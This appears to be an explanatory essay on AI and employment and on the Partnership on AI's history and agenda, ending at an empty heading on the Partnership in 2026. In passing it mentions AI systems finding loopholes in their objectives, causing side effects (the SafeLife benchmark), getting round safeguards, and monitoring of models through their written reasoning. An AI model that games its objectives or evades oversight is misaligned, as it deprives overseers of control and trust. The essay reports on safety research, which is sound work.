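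Economists quickly objected to Gates's proposal to tax robots. Bessen responded in Fortune with *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*. In *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (2017), Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, agreed with Gates that the problem was serious but saw no logic in singling out robots. He gave the example of kiosks that print boarding passes. Such a tax is hard to define, because a tax on "robots" would miss most software, while a tax on everything that saves labour would fall on word processors and tractors.

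IBM opposed a robot tax from the start. Kenny told Congress to "abandon any notion of taxing automation", and Nextgov reports that he called both the tax and a universal basic income "short term cop-outs". He thought the real problem was a shortage of workers with the skills to work alongside AI. In the principles on its website, IBM still rejects taxing automation as a substitute for investing in workers.

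IBM could want its machines to augment people and still consistently think a tax was the wrong way to achieve that. But it also sold automation, and Stuart Russell told Gizmodo that the company feared such taxes because it had staked its future on AI. IBM's remedy was training, which leaves most of the adjustment to workers and schools and assumes that there will be enough new jobs for the people who retrain. In an article published by his office, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has since compared offering only training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". He wants a tax on AI whose rate would rise or fall with the number of jobs that need replacing.

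Gates returned to the subject in August 2026, writing that an American employer pays payroll tax on a new employee's wages but can usually write off a robot at once, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He now also wanted to tax AI tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the proposal. Gates also suggested keeping some occupations "Human Reserved", and Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) raises the question of which jobs would qualify and who would decide.

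Oren Etzioni, one of Bostrom's critics, wrote in GeekWire that he would "sign the robot tax tomorrow" but not the token tax. He argued that a class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a program that replaces a 40-person call centre may use few. He supports the robot tax on the narrower ground that the law should stop favouring machines over people, which leaves firms free to automate wherever a machine really is better.

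### Employment since ChatGPT

The best recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. The paper found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

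Employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The paper's main result is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and the gap among young people comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, not from dismissals.

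Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. In jobs where people mostly use it to augment their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. The companies' message that AI would augment people fits only the second group of jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. They also report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

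One of their suggested explanations casts doubt on IBM's remedy. AI may replace knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a course provides, while complementing knowledge that comes from years of practice. Young people used to get that practice in entry-level jobs.

The labels in the study come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with Claude. In the first edition, in early 2025, 57 percent of the conversations were augmentation and 43 percent automation. By that September the two were about even, and in the January 2026 edition augmentation led again, by 52 percent to 45. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, 77 percent of use was automation in the September 2025 edition. These figures don't measure job losses, since someone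 who has Claude write a letter has automated a task but may just finish work earlier. They do suggest that augmentation is more common when individuals decide how to use AI than when companies build it into their operations.

### IBM and Microsoft as employers and forecasters

In May 2023 Arvind Krishna, who had succeeded Rometty as IBM's chief executive, said the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office work such as human resources. About 26,000 people did such jobs. He said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them, or about 7,800 jobs, within five years. Two years later he said AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but IBM's total employment had gone up because it was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

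In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI could supposedly do. It had rewritten the roles so that junior programmers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. The change resembles what Rometty had promised in 2017 and what happened to bank tellers in the 1990s. IBM states in its principles that AI should make "ALL of us better at our jobs", but it had also replaced some of its staff.

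Microsoft's public forecast changed much more. Nadella had said at Aspen that people should use AI to augment human abilities. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and others who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. His forecast was about tasks, and a job can survive the automation of several of its tasks, as the tellers' jobs did. But if machines do most of the tasks, demand for the work would have to grow enormously to keep the same number of people employed.

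## What was the Partnership on AI set up to do?

Nearly ten years before he made that forecast, Suleyman, then at DeepMind, helped found the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. Five competing companies created it to agree on good practice in AI and explain the technology to the public. Its documents from 2016 to 2018 mention long-term safety a few times but are mostly about systems that companies were already selling or soon would be.

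### The talks among the companies

The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* made the plan for the partnership public on 1 September 2016. Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company had been meeting to discuss "more tangible issues" than the existential threat of science fiction, such as AI's effects on jobs, transport and warfare. DeepMind had asked to take part separately from Google, its owner. IBM's Guruduth Banavar said the companies had been talking informally "for many years", according to KPBS's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

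The newspaper also reported that people in the industry worried regulators would impose rules on AI, so the companies were trying to design a "self-policing organization". Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work on free expression and privacy, and independent assessors check whether member companies keep their commitments. The Partnership also brought companies and campaign groups together, but it did not adopt the independent assessments.

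On the same day, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project funded by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, issued its first report. Its panel thought that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", because AI isn't one thing and its risks differ from field to field. The panel also left out the possibility that machines might become more intelligent than people and threaten them. Peter Stone, a panel member, told the Times that the omission was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this". The Stanford study and the Partnership were separate projects, but Horvitz was behind both, and they gave priority to similar problems.

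Two days later, mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016) complained that unnamed insiders at enormously powerful companies were deciding what counted as benefit and harm, and that the public had "no window" into how they decided. When the Partnership launched at the end of the month, Horvitz promised it would publish details of its meetings online.

### The launch and how people received it

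The companies announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reprints the press release. The members would do research, recommend best practices and publish their work under an open licence. The research would cover whether AI treats people ethically and fairly, how open its workings are, how it affects privacy, whether different systems can work together, how people and AI can collaborate, and how far anyone can rely on the technology. Francesca Rossi, who represented IBM, used her employer's vocabulary in the joint announcement when she welcomed a voice for "users of cognitive systems".

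Statt reports in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that Horvitz told reporters one reason for the Partnership was an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI. But Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student, had analysed 30 years of New York Times articles that discussed AI and found more optimism than anxiety. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* quotes their finding that the discussion had been "consistently more optimistic than pessimistic" since 2009, although worries about loss of control, ethics and work had all grown.

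Journalists mostly took the launch as an attempt to reassure people. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought it was partly meant to defuse public fears, both rational ones about jobs and irrational "or at least premature" ones about robots taking over. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* mentioned fears of AI replacing people "at work and at home". When Apple joined four months later, Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, described the whole organisation as spreading the message that AI can be used for the good of society.

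Oren Etzioni hoped the Partnership would tell the public that AI is more likely to save lives than to end civilisation, according to Sydell (2016) on NPR. Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the AAAI, hoped it would concentrate on current and short-term problems rather than distant doomsday scenarios. KPBS cites what were then recent failures, such as a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from Twitter users and a Tesla crash that killed the driver after the autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. Banavar confirmed that the Partnership's goals were near-term.

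People who had been warning about catastrophe also welcomed the Partnership. The Future of Life Institute covered the launch the next day in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), which called it an "exciting new partnership". The article mostly relayed the founders' statements and did not call on them to study superintelligence. The two organisations were already connected through Rossi, who sat on the institute's scientific advisory board.

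The Partnership's website carried an endorsement from Nick Bostrom, who sat on the same board. He expected AI to have "transformative impacts on society over the coming years and decades" and found it "encouraging that the industry is taking the initiative" to create a forum for sharing best practices. His praise is polite and doesn't mention losing control of AI, and it is weak evidence that he thought the agenda was the right one. He had reason to welcome almost any such forum, because he had argued in *Superintelligence* that developers racing each other would be tempted to skimp on safety, and five of the companies most likely to be in such a race had now promised to talk to each other.

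### Who ran it and who paid

Horvitz and Suleyman became interim co-chairs. The ten-member board would have one seat for each of the five founding companies and five for academics and non-profit groups. Horvitz promised Xconomy that the organisation would be "fiercely independent".

Apple and OpenAI were missing at first. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) reports that Horvitz called Apple "enthusiastic" at the launch and said he hoped it would join. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reports that the founders had invited Apple from the outset and that it had refused. The Partnership said that Apple had been collaborating with it since before the announcement. These accounts are compatible, since a company can take part in discussions for months before it agrees to join formally.

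Both joined on 27 January 2017, Apple as a founding member and OpenAI through a seat on the board. That made twelve trustees, whom MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) lists:

| From the companies | From elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Ralf Herbrich (Amazon) | Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Tom Gruber (Apple) | Jason Furman (Peterson Institute, an economics think tank) |
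| Yann LeCun (Facebook) | Subbarao Kambhampati (AAAI and Arizona State University) |
| Greg Corrado (Google and DeepMind) | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Carol Rose (American Civil Liberties Union) |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |

At least one trustee, Amodei, had worked on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong objective, as first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Around 2009, as president of the AAAI, Horvitz had organised a study in which researchers assessed how likely superintelligence was.

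With six of the twelve board seats, the companies could not outvote the other board members, but they did provide much of the money. At the launch they pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, and Partnership on AI's *About Us* later listed its income sources as dues from for-profit members and grants from foundations. Relying partly on dues gave the Partnership a reason not to drive those members away, regardless of how the board seats were divided.

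The press release says that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Hern (2016), in *'Partnership on AI' formed by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft*, repeated this with the qualifier "at least, it says". The promise covered only the Partnership, and the companies kept their own lobbyists. By April 2018 the wording was firmer and slightly broader. Terah Lyons, the first executive director, told a House subcommittee that the Partnership was "not a lobbying organization" but meant to be "a resource to policymakers", for instance through research on how particular AI systems affect society. Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, also promised that members would contribute to the Partnership's decisions but "never individually dictate" them.

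The Partnership would not police anyone. When reporters asked at the launch whether it was meant to govern the field, Suleyman replied, "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions." He wanted the companies to learn from each other about what was working and what was not. Four weeks earlier, the Times had described a more ambitious, self-policing organisation. Banavar admitted that such a group could not stop rogue uses of AI.

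### The eight tenets

Members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets, which Partnership on AI's *Tenets* sets out. In short:

1. AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible.
2. The members will educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions.
3. They are committed to open research and discussion about the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI.
4. People who research and develop AI should be accountable to a broad range of those with a stake in it.
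5. Businesses should have representatives in the group, so that it understands the problems of particular industries.
6. The members will work to maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges. They will protect privacy and security, respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect, keep researchers socially responsible, make sure that AI is reliable and "operates within secure constraints", and oppose uses that violate international conventions or human rights.
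7. People should be able to understand how AI systems operate.
8. AI scientists and engineers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and openness.

Most of these tenets are too general for anyone to break. The seventh is more definite, and the members were not close to meeting it, because the neural networks behind their best products were very hard to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg admitted this difficulty to Congress in April 2018, about a week before Lyons submitted the tenets to Congress. The seventh tenet was an aim, and Facebook didn't have to meet it to be a member.

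The sixth tenet covers the most. The press noticed its human rights clause, which seemed to rule out some weapons and surveillance, but Statt could not see how the group would stop a member from taking defence contracts. SiliconANGLE wondered whether the clause also covered online censorship. The wording seems to have changed after the launch. Both reports quote a tenet against violating "international conventions on human rights", while the text Lyons gave Congress has "international conventions or human rights". The later version is wider, since many conventions, such as those on weapons, are not about human rights.

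The phrase "operates within secure constraints" is the closest any tenet comes to the loss-of-control argument, but it would apply equally to a superintelligence and to a hospital database that needs protection from hackers.

### The thematic pillars

The Partnership organised its work around six "thematic pillars". The pillars include no dates, but the examples under each show fairly well how far into the future it extends.

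| Pillar | Problems it names | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Critical AI | Systems that support or replace human decisions, above all in healthcare and transport, may be unsafe or may not fit the ethics and preferences of the people they affect. | Systems in use or nearly ready |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | Data and design choices can contain hidden biases, which systems then repeat. Systems often can't explain their inferences. | Systems in use |
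| AI, Labor, and the Economy | Automation may disrupt jobs, and the gains may not be widely shared. | Already under way, with no end date |
| Collaborations Between People and AI Systems | People need to know what a system has understood and how confident it is. Someone has to coordinate the human and machine parts of a task, and systems may be unsure what people want. | Mostly current products |
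| Social and Societal Influences of AI | AI may affect privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights. Personalised information may manipulate people, deliberately or not. | Systems in use |
| AI and Social Good | Education, housing, public health and sustainability could all benefit from more work with AI. | Quick projects as well as "moonshots" |

The pillar uses "safety-critical" in the engineers' sense, for systems whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the brakes of a train. The Partnership hoped AI would prevent "thousands of needless deaths" in medicine and on the roads, and planned to study best practices for using it there. Although safety came first on the list, the pillar covered serious problems such as a car braking too late or a program missing a tumour, not the risks Bostrom wrote about.

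The Partnership's goals do contain a hint of the long-term worry. The four goals are to develop best practices, to advance public understanding, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to support socially beneficial uses of AI. The first lists qualities that best practices should address, including "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness". In writing about advanced AI, containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels that its makers allow, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. Security engineers also use the word for limiting the damage from a break-in. It is unclear from the goals which sense the Partnership intended. The word doesn't appear in the launch press release or in any of the pillars, and nobody built a programme on it, though perhaps someone in the drafting group cared enough about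 it to get it onto the list.

One of the Partnership's six pillars was devoted to augmentation. It described the promise of AI that can "augment the perception, cognition, and problem-solving abilities of people", such as programs that help doctors diagnose more accurately or help drivers avoid crashes. The message that IBM and Microsoft were giving their customers had thus become part of a joint body's research agenda. But the pillar was more cautious than the advertising. It also called for ways to show people how confident a system is, which a doctor needs to know to override the machine at the right moments.

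The same pillar includes a proposal for "enabling AI systems to work with people to resolve uncertainties about human goals". This is very close to the subject of *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot leaves its off switch alone because it is unsure what its owner wants. The research topic most relevant to loss of control was therefore listed under helpful tools for doctors and drivers, while the safety pillar had nothing as specific.

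When the Partnership did look far ahead, it usually focused on benefits. The "moonshots" in the last pillar are "ambitious big bets that could have far-reaching impacts". In their letter as founding co-chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman look forward to "the long-term dream of mastering the computational science of intelligence", which sounds rather like AGI. The letter covers concerns about safety, fairness, transparency, jobs and AI's influence on people, but not what else might change if the dream came true.

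Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) likened several of the pillars to the Asilomar principles, which researchers had agreed on at the Future of Life Institute's conference that January. The two sets do overlap on transparency, safety and shared prosperity. But the pillars have no counterpart to the Asilomar principle, listed under longer-term issues, that people must plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact.

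In May 2017, Data & Society, a research institute that had just joined the Partnership, listed a seventh pillar called "Special Initiatives". The list that Lyons gave Congress in April 2018 did not include it, although she said that the Partnership would still consider projects outside the pillars if they suited its tenets.

### The members

On 16 May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 new members. Eight were companies, including Intel, Sony and Salesforce. The other fourteen included Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, UNICEF and two academic centres interested in the long term: Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

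The board had just held a two-day retreat in Chicago, where it decided on working groups, a fellowship for people from non-profit organisations, a prize for the best paper on AI and society, and a series of "AI Grand Challenges". Its guests were the journalist Julia Angwin, known for investigating racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, and James Manyika, the director of McKinsey's economic research institute, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, both known for work on the economy and human behaviour. Their expertise suited the pillars on fairness and jobs.

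In October, the Partnership on AI announced the appointment of Lyons, who had helped to run the White House's AI initiative in 2016. Another 21 members joined that month, including Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell directs at Berkeley. The Partnership now had 53 members, including 19 companies, counting Google and DeepMind separately. Three of the 53 worked mainly on the risks of much more capable AI: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre. OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre spent part of their time on the subject.

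People who worried about catastrophe were members of the Partnership from its first year, but they were a small minority among the human rights groups, universities and software companies. The human rights groups had their own good reasons to put present-day harms first, so some of the near-term emphasis probably came from them and not from the companies.

It was less clear how much influence any of the non-profit members would have. Xconomy wondered how much sway they would hold when their views conflicted with the companies' business interests. In her testimony, Lyons acknowledged that taking part was often unpaid work, which a campaign group can afford less easily than Google can. She said the Partnership was developing a programme to support such groups. By November 2018 the Partnership had more than 80 member organisations, according to the jobs site PowerToFly's account of its second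 annual meeting.

### The first working groups

The members held their first general meeting in Berlin in October 2017. Heer (2018), a computer scientist who took part, writes in the short account *The Partnership on AI* that the discussions covered all the pillars and, together with later surveys of the members, led to three working groups. Each group had one chair from a company and one from elsewhere. The groups first met in the spring and summer of 2018. On 1 August they published their charters in Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* (2018), which put the number of participants at over 150.

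The group on AI, labour and the economy came first. Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society in India and Michael Chui of McKinsey chaired it, and its task was to explore how to minimise the disruption AI may cause to workers and labour markets. In Partnership on AI's *"AI, Labor, and the Economy" Working Group launches in New York City*, the group recognises that there are "myriad views" on what a good outcome would be. It planned to study evidence on the question before recommending anything.

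Edward Felten of Princeton and Verity Harding of DeepMind led the 70-member group on fairness, transparency and accountability. Heer, a member, summarises its charter as finding standards and practices that reduce the risk of AI undermining "fairness, equality, due process, civil liberties, or human rights". It soon became the most concrete of the three groups. After one meeting in London, it had four projects: short introductions to each of its three themes, a set of case studies, a series of competitions, and guidance for companies on how to consult the communities their systems affect.

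Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft chaired the safety group, the only one of the three whose stated task extends to much more capable systems. Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, the group's charter, describes how to make sure that AI is safe as "an urgent short-term question" in medicine, transport, engineering and computer security. It also calls this "a pressing longer-term question", because more capable technologies will need "social and technical foundations" that keep them safe and predictable. It then raises questions that matter over any timescale: who decides what counts as safe, how developers should choose the values they build into a system, and how much say users and regulators should have.

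The list of topics is narrower:

- defining and designing safety-critical AI
- attacks on machine-learning systems already in use
- ways to measure how safe and predictable a system is
- AI and computer security
- collecting, labelling and sharing data
- human factors, meaning how people behave when they work with a system

Attacks on systems in use are a present-day problem, and data labelling and human factors mostly are too. Better ways to measure predictability could also help with far more capable systems, and the charter says that its list isn't complete. But two years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the charter does not mention systems that find loopholes in their objectives, systems that humans cannot supervise closely enough, or whether a system would let people correct it. A member could have proposed work on those problems, but would have had to persuade a group that had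 chosen six other items to start with.

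## Did the Partnership on AI turn the industry away from catastrophic risk?

The record suggests that the companies had a joint body for almost seven years and made little use of it to address catastrophic risk. There is less support for the stronger criticism that the Partnership turned them away from the subject. The Partnership's early documents did give far more space to present-day harms than to losing control of AI. But for the stronger criticism to be true, the companies must have been moving towards the subject in 2016, the Partnership must have turned them away from it, and they must have stayed away.

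### Where the companies were heading in 2016

Most of the companies were not turning their attention to catastrophic risk before the Partnership. The researchers who planned it had already chosen to focus on what The New York Times called "more tangible issues". Baum (2016) wrote the week after the launch that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who had called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

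The Partnership's agenda is better evidence of what its founders already thought than of any change the Partnership made in their thinking. The best evidence of a shift away from catastrophic risk is Eric Horvitz, who asked for deeper study of loss of control in 2015 and a year later was co-chairing the Partnership, which did not take up that study. But Horvitz already considered the risk very small and remote, and he helped to write the agenda.

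DeepMind and OpenAI are the exceptions, because both were working on general intelligence and its safety. If the Partnership turned anyone away from catastrophic risk, the effect should be visible at those two companies.

### Work on harms already happening

Much of what the Partnership produced after 2018 fits the claim. An early example is its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019. It sets out ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements for using software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. American courts use such software, and California had passed a law, Senate Bill 10, that would require courts to use it when deciding whom to hold before trial.

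A tool can be accurate on its own data and still predict the wrong thing. It may predict arrests well in one place and badly in another, and it scores a defendant by what similar people did. The Partnership's report cites a Wisconsin case in which the court noted that a young, unemployed offender could score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The Partnership concluded that courts should not detain anyone on the basis of a score alone. The tools were a form of augmentation, since they advised judges. The report recommended that each prediction show its margin of error and that judges be trained to interpret it.

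Between 30 and 40 member organisations contributed to the report, but they could not agree on whether a better tool might one day justify detaining people without individual hearings. The report named no companies, according to VentureBeat.

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership sponsored, collects public reports of harm from AI systems. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled it on aviation, where engineers learn from records of past crashes, and argued that AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because they had no such record. The database held more than 1,000 reports by November 2020 and more than 3,300 four years later, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Small failures of the same kind, such as a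 system getting round a safeguard, can be added only after someone has put the system to use and a journalist has noticed the failure.

The Partnership spent a small share of its time on advanced systems. It later organised its work into five programmes, which Partnership on AI describes as covering inclusion, labour, media, fairness and safety. Even the safety programme's examples were medicine, finance, transport and social media. Partnership on AI lists seven posts from mid-July to mid-October 2020. One was about the safety of learning agents, and the others covered subjects such as workers' well-being, diversity in the field and making art with AI.

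### Work on more capable systems

That one post was about SafeLife, a game for testing whether an AI agent damages its surroundings while pursuing a goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated the same problem with a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe the game in *SafeLife 1.0*. They based it on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so one careless move can set off changes across the whole board.

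The agent earns three points for each living cell it creates in a marked area and one for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green cells, which are often fragile and in the way, don't affect its score. The agent therefore has to learn, without instruction, not to damage them.

To measure the damage, the program runs a copy of the board without the agent and compares where the green cells end up. Some boards change at random, so it averages over 1,000 states of each version. The cost of shifting a cell by *d* squares is:

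*cost = tanh(d / 5)*

The penalty for moving a cell is about 0.2 for one square and about 0.76 for five, and the penalty for destroying it is 1. In one set of levels, the agent must reach an exit by going through either a pattern that will grow back or one that won't. Stepping on either looks much the same at first, so a safe agent has to predict the later effects.

Wainwright and Eckersley found that agents trained with a standard method did their tasks well but caused large side effects. Outside researchers soon used SafeLife too. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested agents that also had to preserve their ability to pursue a second, unrelated goal, on the theory that an agent that damages its surroundings usually loses options too. The paper found the game a harder test than DeepMind's earlier gridworlds, which had one possible side effect per level.

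Peter Eckersley, who had become the Partnership's director of research, also wrote about AGI. The subtitle of Eckersley (2019), *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is "why your AGI should not have a utility function". A utility function is a formula that ranks every possible outcome. Philosophers have shown that some sets of plausible moral principles rank outcomes in a circle. One principle makes B at least as good as A, another makes C at least as good as B, and a third makes A better than C. Eckersley suggested building machines that treat some of these comparisons as uncertain, and proved that at least two must be uncertain. If only the comparison between A and C were uncertain, the other two would settle it by making C at least as good as A.

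A machine with such a conflict could stop and ask a person, like the unsure robot in the off-switch game. Eckersley thought the problem already arose in hospital software and autonomous weapons. He said the views were his own, not the Partnership's.

SafeLife and Eckersley's paper show that the Partnership let its staff work on catastrophic risk. But only a few people produced them, and an organisation with dozens of corporate members could have done much more.

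The Partnership's work on publication norms involved more of them. In February 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, for fear that people would misuse it. This raised the question of when researchers should hold back a result, which matters for catastrophic risk because nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public. The Partnership's 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations for anticipating harm before publishing. The Partnership says Meta cited the paper when it released its language model OPT-175B, but the citation doesn't show that the paper changed how Meta released the model.

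The *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* followed in October 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The guidance sets stricter expectations for developers of more capable models and recommends releasing the most advanced ones in stages. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, an institute concerned with advanced systems, was in the working group, according to a press release on Jotup. The guidance is good evidence that the Partnership could take up such questions, but little can be inferred from it about the years before ChatGPT, when the Partnership had written nothing comparable.

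### Safety research inside DeepMind and OpenAI

Joining the Partnership did not stop DeepMind or OpenAI from building up long-term safety teams. In June 2017, when both were members, their researchers jointly published a method for teaching a machine a goal that is hard to write down. A person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips, and the program infers the goal from these choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. One of the researchers, Dario Amodei, was on the Partnership's board at the time. OpenAI later used a descendant of the method to train ChatGPT.

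DeepMind published its safety gridworlds in November 2017. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team lasted less than a year. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI before the team was created, to found a rival, Anthropic. OpenAI clearly had trouble keeping its commitment to safety, but the Partnership is not a plausible cause.

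There is little sign that Amazon, Apple, Facebook or IBM had comparable teams in those years. There was little sign of them before 2016 either, so their apparent absence isn't evidence that the Partnership changed anything.

### Access Now's resignation

Human rights groups had the opposite complaint, that the Partnership did too little about present harms. Access Now, which defends human rights online, joined in 2019. It told its supporters at the time that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that new, binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

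In its resignation letter, Access Now said there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult campaign groups systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw that the Partnership would not support one.

The members were deeply divided on facial recognition. VentureBeat (2020) noted that the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership had published an explanation of how facial recognition works but had taken no position on its use. Terah Lyons, the executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership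 had been running programmes for only two years. She mentioned a competition to detect faked videos, in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part, but declined to name the companies that had changed their practices on fairness. She also said the Partnership had done no research on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies.

This episode is some evidence against the diversion theory. If the Partnership could not get Amazon to change its position on a product that many members opposed, it probably could not have redirected research at DeepMind.

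### Other reasons for the near-term agenda

The Partnership had more than 100 members and worked by consensus, and such a body tends to avoid subjects that divide its members. Superintelligence divided them, since they included both Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell's centre. Facial recognition, a present-day issue, divided them too. The need for consensus therefore explains the Partnership's caution on both subjects. If it had been deliberately diverting attention from distant risks, strong action on nearby ones would have worked better.

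The state of the technology mattered too. In 2018 the members could examine software that courts were already using, but AGI did not exist. The harms from existing systems were also visible. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March, and campaigners could point to defendants whom courts had held partly on a program's advice. If this explanation is right, we would expect the Partnership to have turned to more capable systems as they appeared. It did so with its guidance on foundation models and later its work on agents.

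These explanations don't rule out self-interest. A company that wanted to avoid awkward commitments about advanced AI would have been content with a slow body that needed everyone's agreement, but there is no direct evidence that any of the founders thought this way.

### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body separate from the Partnership. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines frontier models as large, versatile models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, and limits membership to organisations that develop and deploy them. The Forum's research agenda is much closer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* than the Partnership's had been. It includes scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In the announcement, the companies also praised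 the Partnership's "important contributions" and offered to work with it.

The companies had several reasons to start a new group. Five days earlier the White House had announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including one to set up or join a forum on frontier safety. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject urgent, and two months earlier the heads of several laboratories had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. A small group of developers can also share details that are too dangerous to send to 100 organisations, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

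As a group of developers, the Frontier Model Forum also has no campaigners. The Partnership is a charity with outsiders on its board, while the Forum has the tax status of a trade association and a board of its members' representatives. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum states in *Our mission* that it "does not engage in lobbying", though its members lobby for themselves.

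Amazon and Meta later joined the Frontier Model Forum, according to BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*, so most of the Partnership's founders now belonged to a body for "addressing significant risks to public safety and national security". The Forum's *Publications* lists ten briefs between February 2025 and July 2026, half of which concern biological or similar weapons. Fewer deal directly with loss of control. One from January 2026 covers whether people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

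The Forum is strong evidence that the companies did not stay away from catastrophic risk. It also suggests that the Partnership had not become the place where they wanted to discuss it. An earlier start on shared safety tests might have helped, but nobody can say how much, because the systems that most needed testing did not exist in 2017.

### The Partnership in 2026

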